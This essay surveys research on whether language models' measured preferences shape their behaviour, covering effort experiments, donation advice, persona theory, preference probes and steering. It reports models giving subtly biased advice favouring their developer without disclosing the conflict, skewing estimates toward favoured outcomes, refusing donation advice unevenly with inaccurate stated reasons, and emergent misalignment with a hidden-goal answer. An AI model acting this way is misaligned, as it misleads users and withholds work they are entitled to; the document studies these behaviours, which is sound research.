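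Ackerman's answer doesn't apply to another of the researchers' experiments, which kept the task fixed. The researchers put a sentence before each task, such as a promise of $1,000 for success or a warning that effort would make no real difference. The promises and other encouraging sentences raised the models' reported motivation but had mixed effects on their work. Calling the task futile or meaningless reliably reduced effort and quality. In four of the five models, the threat of losing money had a stronger effect than the promise of earning it.

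These results mostly agree with Zhou and Ackerman's, since discouragement lowered quality more dependably than rewards raised it. The sentence about futility contains the phrase "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction. The result for the threat of losing money fits this pattern less well. A model has no money to lose, so a plausible explanation is that it has learned from human writing how people respond to such threats.

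### Preferences that predict advice

A ranking that doesn't improve an essay can still predict what a model recommends. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, had five leading models from two unnamed developers compare 72 possible recipients of donations. Choices between pairs and direct rankings gave nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.91 or 0.92. In separate conversations, the researchers then tested several kinds of behaviour:

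| Behaviour | Relation to the model's ranking |
|---|---|
| Recommending one of two recipients to a user | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 recipients | Correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for lower-ranked recipients in all five models (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Answering reading questions correctly | Better for preferred recipients in two models, worse in one, no relation in two |
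| Completing longer tasks with software tools | No significant difference in any model |

For the reading questions, the user told the model that a correct answer would win $1,000 for a named recipient. In the model with the strongest positive relation between preference and accuracy, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment could easily miss an effect that small, so the two studies are compatible. The tests with software tools used only ten recipients per model, and Slama and colleagues acknowledge that they could also have missed small effects.

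The very high correlations with advice are less surprising given that the two prompts posed nearly the same question. To measure preferences, the researchers asked which recipient has "the most positive impact on the world". When they asked for advice on dividing $100,000, they specified that "more useful" recipients should get more. The result shows that a model's judgment of the recipients carries over from one conversation to another, but not that the model wants any of them to receive the money. A good adviser with no personal interest in the matter would also recommend the recipient it thought did the most good.

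The refusals are harder to explain, because a model that ranks one recipient low could just recommend the other. Perhaps training to avoid controversial subjects made the models more likely to refuse when they saw certain names. The reasons they gave were not always reliable. When one model refused to answer a reading question, it was more likely to give cheating as the reason if the prize would go to a recipient it ranked low, although the competition was the same for every recipient. The pattern wasn't general, since another model refused more often when the prize would go to a recipient it ranked high.

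Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak effects on performance. Training to be helpful may suppress the influence of preferences when a user needs help, so preferences could matter more where that training is weaker. Or the rankings may reflect associations learned from text, which are enough to order a list but have little other influence.

### Guiding an answer and motivating effort

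A model can use its ranking of outcomes to give advice without being motivated by it. If a user asks which charity deserves a donation, the model can answer from the ranking, just as donors could consult a printed table of charity ratings, which has no motives. Effort is different. If a model is promised an outcome involving pandas for writing an essay on bike lanes, that outcome is irrelevant to the essay's content, so it can improve the essay only by making the model work harder or more carefully.

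Some tasks fall between the two. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that a bet with a friend would send money to a good cause if the estimate came out above a certain number, and to a bad cause otherwise. In other runs the good cause got the money if the estimate came out at or below that number. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without a bet, so an unbiased model would land on the good side about half the time. The researchers measured bias as

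$$b=2\,(p-0.5)$$

where $p$ is the share of estimates on the good side. The most biased models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored about 0.8, which means landing on the good side 90% of the time. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, or 58%.

So a promised outcome can change what a model writes. Unlike in the essay competition, though, the estimate itself decides where the money goes, and giving a different number takes no more skill or care. The bias may not depend on good causes, since it was about as strong when the only consequence was that the user and the friend might have to run 200 metres naked. Some of it could come from a tendency to give users the result they seem to want.

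A smaller, exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues comes closer to measuring effort. They told three models to send bitcoin to various recipients, using a payment tool that always returned an error, and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. In other conversations, the models rated how much they would like each recipient to get a donation. The correlation between these ratings and the number of attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

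This is the best evidence so far against a general claim that preferences don't affect effort. Only the beneficiary changes, not the task, so Ackerman's answer about comparing different tasks doesn't apply. These models are also more capable than most of the seven in the essay competition, which left out the latest leading models because of their cost. But the correlations are based on fewer than 20 recipients, and repeating a failed payment is not the same as working more carefully. A model may also stop earlier out of caution about a recipient, to check with the user. In an example with an animal charity, Claude stopped after three attempts and asked whether to continue. Comparing equally uncontroversial recipients that the model prefers to different degrees would help separate caution from motivation.

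### Biased advice without a motive

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that seemingly misaligned preferences "are not necessarily a safety concern", and Ackerman's post makes the stronger claim that they are likely not one. Their results make it less likely that these models secretly work harder for outcomes they rank high, but the conclusion is too broad if it also covers advice. The same models tended to rank saving people in sub-Saharan Africa above saving people in Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims above Christians. If an aid agency asked one of them how to distribute medicine, such a ranking could affect the answer even if it never made the model write a better essay. Slama and colleagues' study makes this plausible, but it didn't test rankings of nationalities or religions, so someone would need to ask the models the aid agency's question directly.

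Betley and colleagues found biased advice in a more ordinary setting. A user with an interesting job is offered duller but better-paid work and asks for research on how much interesting work matters. One study suggests that employees can make a dull job more meaningful. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its replies when the offer came from Anthropic, its developer, but in only 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. It also described the study as more favourable to changing jobs when the offer was from Anthropic.

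This bias could mislead the user regardless of whether Claude is trying to help Anthropic recruit or has learned to associate the company with good things. The user would have trouble noticing it, because any single list of studies looks reasonable and the bias appears only across many replies. Claude Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 55% of its replies when Anthropic made the offer, but most of the other models mentioned a possible bias less than 1% of the time.

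Developers and users can reduce this kind of bias without knowing its cause. Betley and colleagues had two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, pick the best of several answers in a file. One model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them to different models at random. Both agents favoured answers labelled as coming from stronger models. When told to load only the questions and answers, without the labels, the agents no longer showed the bias.

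## Whose preferences are measured: the model's, the assistant character's or those of the people imitated

Deleting the labels from a file removes a bias whatever its cause, but predicting where else the bias will appear is harder because it depends on whose preference it is. A preference of the language model as a whole should affect everything the model writes, while a preference of the assistant character should change when the model writes as someone else. Alternatively, the model may only be copying choices it has read about.

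### One character out of many

Marks and colleagues favour a version of the second answer, which they call the persona selection model. In pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AIs from science fiction. Post-training then selects one persona, the Assistant, and refines it. On this view, someone who talks to Claude is talking to something like a character in a story the model is writing.

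To predict what a training example will do, you ask what sort of character would give that answer. In the strictest version of the idea, training works like Bayes' rule:

$$P(c\mid x,y)\propto P(c)\,P(y\mid x,c)$$

Here $c$ is a character, $x$ the prompt and $y$ the answer in the training example. Suppose 1% of the characters who might be answering are malicious. They slip a security hole into a user's code half the time, and everyone else does so 5% of the time. Training on one example with a security hole raises the malicious share to 0.005/(0.005 + 0.0495), or about 9%. This could explain emergent misalignment, where training a model to write insecure code also leads it to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues think the strict version goes somewhat too far.

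One reader objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as well, because most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious. In the example, 91% of the characters are still not malicious. Marks and colleagues reply that malice only has to become more common than it was before training, and that the security holes in the training data look deliberate. That is a good answer in this case, but the finding helped persuade Marks of the theory, so it can't also count as a successful prediction.

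For tests of values, the theory implies that a base model has no single set of answers. It answers as whoever the context suggests is filling in the form, so a little context should change the result. A tuned model should answer as the Assistant unless the prompt gives it another role. The tuned model may also have traits that nobody trained. When the researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about hiding a secret goal, the model named making paperclips as the goal, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI.

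Evidence from inside the models also supports the theory. Internal features that researchers find in a base model mostly still work in its tuned version. The direction in a model's activity that separates the Assistant from other characters already exists in base models, where it seems to mark helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues concede that current methods may be better at finding reused features than new ones, which would make the theory look stronger than it is.

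### A coin that favours the harmless task

One of their own experiments fits the theory less well. The prompt is a user's message that offers two tasks and says a coin flip will decide between them. Heads means working out the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means planning how to poison a city's water. The message breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the prompt, it systematically favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually gave each result a probability of about 50%.

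Unlike most questions about values, the coin-flip question has a known right answer for a model that only predicts people, because coins are fair. The tuned model is also predicting the user's words, not the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model itself may have taken on the Assistant's preferences, that it may predict stories will turn out as the Assistant prefers, or that the Assistant's traits may carry over into other text. They accept that tuned models are not pure predictors.

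Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the test on open models with 400 prompts, balancing the order of the tasks and what heads meant. The score is the probability of the harmless result minus that of the harmful one. Base models scored near zero, apart from a mild lean in the largest Qwen 2.5. Among the tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.08, Gemma 3 27B scored 0.58, and Qwen 2.5 14B scored 0.66, which means it gave the harmless result 83% of the time. One small Gemma model leaned slightly toward the harmful result.

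In the ordinary assistant version of OLMo 3.1, the lean appeared at the DPO stage. It never appeared in OLMo 3's reasoning version, which also went through DPO but with pairs ranked by the quality of reasoning instead of an assistant's conduct. The lean also changes with the assistant's character. When Nguyen tested copies of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had fine-tuned on reckless advice about sports or money, the score fell to −0.14 and −0.17, although the user messages in that training were ordinary and harmless.

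But every pair in Nguyen's test sets a harmless task against a harmful one, so a general tendency to steer away from harmful text could produce the same lean without any preference between tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changes the subject when given the start of a recipe for anthrax in a prompt with no assistant. Nguyen found that the lean was stronger for the tasks the assistant most clearly rejected when asked (a correlation of 0.46 across pairs), but the most harmful tasks would be chosen least often under either explanation. A cleaner test would use the coin to decide between two harmless tasks, one of which the assistant likes better.

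### Finding a preference inside the model

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg and colleagues looked for the internal signal behind choices between tasks. They had two tuned models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B, choose which of two tasks to complete, and turned the choices into a utility for each of 6,000 tasks. They then gave the model each task alone and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, at or near the end of the user's message. A linear probe predicts a task's utility from these numbers:

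$$\hat\mu=w^\top x+b$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, and the fitting procedure picks the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that best reproduce the utilities of 4,000 tasks. The weights define a direction in the model's activations, which the researchers call the preference vector. On tasks not used in the fitting, the probe's predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. Because the probe is applied to one task at a time, its accuracy can't come from detecting which of two options the model is about to name.

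It could still succeed by recognizing the kind of task. If a model likes mathematics, a probe that detects mathematics will predict its choices well. An ice cream can be represented as cold, which is descriptive, or as good, which is evaluative. The probes in *Utility Engineering* left this question open. Gilg and colleagues set three conditions for calling a representation evaluative:

- It predicts preferences for new kinds of task. When the researchers left out one topic at a time, the correlation was still 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen.
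- It changes when the preference changes and the task stays the same. They edited one sentence of a ten-sentence biography so that the character loved or hated some subject. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the matching task's score changed more than that of any of the other 49 tasks.
- Altering it changes the choice. They added the vector to Gemma's activations on one task and subtracted it on the other, and the chance of choosing the first task went from about 1% to 99% as they varied the strength and sign. A random direction had no effect.

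A second probe, fitted as a baseline to the output of a text encoder (a separate model that turns text into numbers), predicted the utilities less well than the probes on Gemma and Qwen, especially for new topics. But the encoder's probe also learned from the utilities and picked up some evaluation from them, so the baseline is not purely descriptive.

The steering result is the strongest evidence that the vector can influence choices, but two other results limit what it shows. In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, the same intervention moved Qwen's choices by only 6 percentage points, although the probe predicted Qwen's choices better than Gemma's. And when the researchers removed the vector from Gemma's activations, 98% to 99% of choices stayed the same. The vector is therefore not necessary for Gemma to choose, even though steering with it can decide the choice.

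### The same signal under an evil persona

The researchers then prompted Gemma to be Damien Kross, a man who enjoys cruelty and despises constructive work. They compared the probe's scores for harmful replies and for harmless replies on the same topics. The table shows the average score of the harmful replies minus that of the harmless ones:

| | Gemma's preference vector | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|
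| Assistant | −4.52 | −3.23 |
| Evil persona | +1.15 | −1.01 |

The probe was trained only on the Assistant's choices, yet under the evil persona it scored the harmful replies higher. The encoder's probe, given the same conversation, did not reverse. The reversal was clear only on Gemma at the end of the reply. On Qwen, and at the end of the user's message, the gap in scores shrank towards zero without changing sign.

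The evil persona's utilities correlate at −0.15 with the Assistant's, so a probe that tracked only the Assistant's utilities would do worse than chance on them. The Assistant's probe reached +0.24, but this is still weak, since it accounts for only about 6% of the variation. Steering with the vector worked much better. It moved choices under all six personas tested and could make the evil persona pick a helpful task, so the vector is unlikely to measure only obedience to the persona prompt.

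Gilg and colleagues found that each probe's errors were biased towards the persona it was trained on. They found no bias shared by all the probes, and the Assistant had no special place among the personas. A shared bias might be expected if one agent with its own tastes were behind all the personas. Personas seem to use some of the same machinery to represent what is good, but they differ in which things they represent as good.

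This may apply only to characters that a prompt creates. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist, the Assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe correlated at +0.05 with the Assistant's utilities. But milder characters fine-tuned into Llama 3.1 8B did share the signal.

### What the base model already has

The paper does not compare the model with a base model, but Gilg tried this earlier in the project. A probe on the pretrained version of Gemma predicted the tuned version's utilities for new topics with a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.82 for a probe on the tuned version and 0.35 for a small text encoder. The largest gains from post-training were on subjects such as harmful requests, mathematics and coding.

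Readers doubted that the comparison was fair. One pointed out that the probe read the tuned model at a marker the base model had never been trained on. Gilg had used the last token of the prompt for the base model instead, but agreed that the gap could exist simply because post-training teaches a model to gather information at the boundary between turns. The 22-million-parameter encoder was also a weak baseline, and with a much larger encoder, the text alone did almost as well as the base model. So there is little evidence that the base model's activity contained more than a good description of each task.

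Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, compared the stages directly. They computed the difference between a model's average activations on passages about pleasant states, such as contentment, and on passages about unpleasant ones, such as dread. They then had the model read descriptions of two invented places, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, and added this difference to its activations only while it read about one of them. Afterwards, the model chose where to continue. In five of seven tuned models, the more positive the added signal was, the more the model favoured that place, although the text was the same each time.

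The direction for pleasant and unpleasant was almost identical at every stage of OLMo 2 32B, including the base model. But the base model's choices hardly depended on this direction, and its effect on choices emerged mainly during DPO. Berg and Kaiser conclude that preference optimization connects an existing representation to choice. This is less certain because the base model also hardly responded to openly pleasant or unpleasant descriptions, so it may not have treated the final question as a choice.

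The signal seems to mark a place as good or bad for anyone, rather than recording how a visit felt to the model. When the descriptions were of visits by a woman called Maya, the effect on the model's own choice was about the same size. The signal also changed the model's predictions for someone who had visited neither place.

### Copying a choice that shows nothing

A preference can also come straight from the prompt. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B about two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which trade one for one. In the first study, they told the models that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, and so gave up money to get Tenits. In the second, they said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This is no evidence that people like Tenits better, because anyone who thought the currencies equal would also take the 12 Tenits.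 The researchers swapped the currencies' names in half the runs.

The models then gave their "own preferences" between a sure amount and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal chances. They took the sure amount more often when it was in the currency people had chosen, whereas models with no favourite currency should take a sure 10 Tenits as often as a sure 10 Tanas. The effect was 0.61 standard deviations in the first study and 0.72 in the second, where people's choices were uninformative. The paper also gives 0.82 for the first study, so it is unclear which effect was larger. In every reply in the second study, GPT-4o inferred that people preferred the currency they had chosen.

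Copying was less common when it meant accepting a lower payoff. In the first study, 37.5% of runs followed people's preference when the sure amount was 10, but only 17% did when the sure amount was 5, which was half of what the lottery was worth.

Yechiam and Tarabeih call this copying illogical, which is too strong. Their prompt said that people "tend to treat them differently" and gave the choices as examples. A cooperative reader might well conclude that people like Tenits, and it can make sense to hold the money that other people want. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would conclude the same.

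The models' choices in a third study are harder to defend as good sense. The models read about an experiment in which people either avoided or accepted bets that could lose money, and then decided on the same bets. Their choices moved towards those of the participants, by the same amount whether the experiment had 43 participants or 10,583. In a fourth study, reading a paper that reported strong aversion to losses made the models more averse to losses. This is weaker evidence of copying, because the prompt told them to answer using only the information provided.

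### Telling the readings apart

| Whose preference | What should follow | Results that fit | Results that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's | The same lean whoever is speaking | Tuned models tilt the user's coin | An evil persona reverses the scores of harmful replies |
| The character's | The lean changes with the character | The evil persona; training on reckless advice reverses the coin | The coin tilts where the Assistant isn't speaking |
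| Copied from people | Reports of people's choices change the answer; base models share the lean | Tenits and Tanas | Base models treat the coin as fair |

The Assistant character's preferences can explain most of these results, provided that the character's traits also affect text the model writes for other speakers. But that condition makes this explanation hard to distinguish from one in which the preferences are the model's own. Nguyen acknowledges that the coin test can't separate the two, and suggests training models into several distinct characters to see whether the coin results change to match each character's preferences. If the coin always favoured harmless tasks, even when the model was trained to be a character with other tastes, the preference would look more like the model's own.

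A preference can also be both copied from people and part of the assistant character, because an agreeable assistant may go along with popular choices, and a character built from human text will have human tastes. Where a preference came from doesn't determine when it applies.

Some apparent evidence of a preference fits all three readings. Betley and colleagues asked models to break a tie at random between two leisure activities for a user. Several models more often picked the activity they had rated higher, even when they had a clock they could have used to randomize. This could be the model's or the character's preference overriding the request. But tuned models are bad at random draws and tend to give the most probable answer, and if people often praise an activity, a model may be more likely both to rate it highly and to pick it.

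The theory that an assistant is a human-like character also does not easily explain the results of the essay competition. A faithful imitation of a person should have written better essays for the outcomes it ranked high, unless post-training had stopped its preferences from affecting its effort.

Philosophers also ask what in these systems could be a mind. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider three candidates the strongest: a running instance of the model, a persona within such an instance, and a persona of the model as a whole. Gilg and colleagues think that having interests of one's own requires broadly consistent preferences, which would make a persona a better candidate than a model that can play both the Assistant and Damien Kross.

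Nobody has yet run these tests on the preferences that caused the most alarm, such as GPT-4o's preference for saving Japanese over American lives. Researchers could let a user's coin flip decide which group survives, repeat the forced choices under several personas, and run both tests on a base model from the same family. GPT-4o's own base model is not public, so they would first have to find the same preference in an open model.
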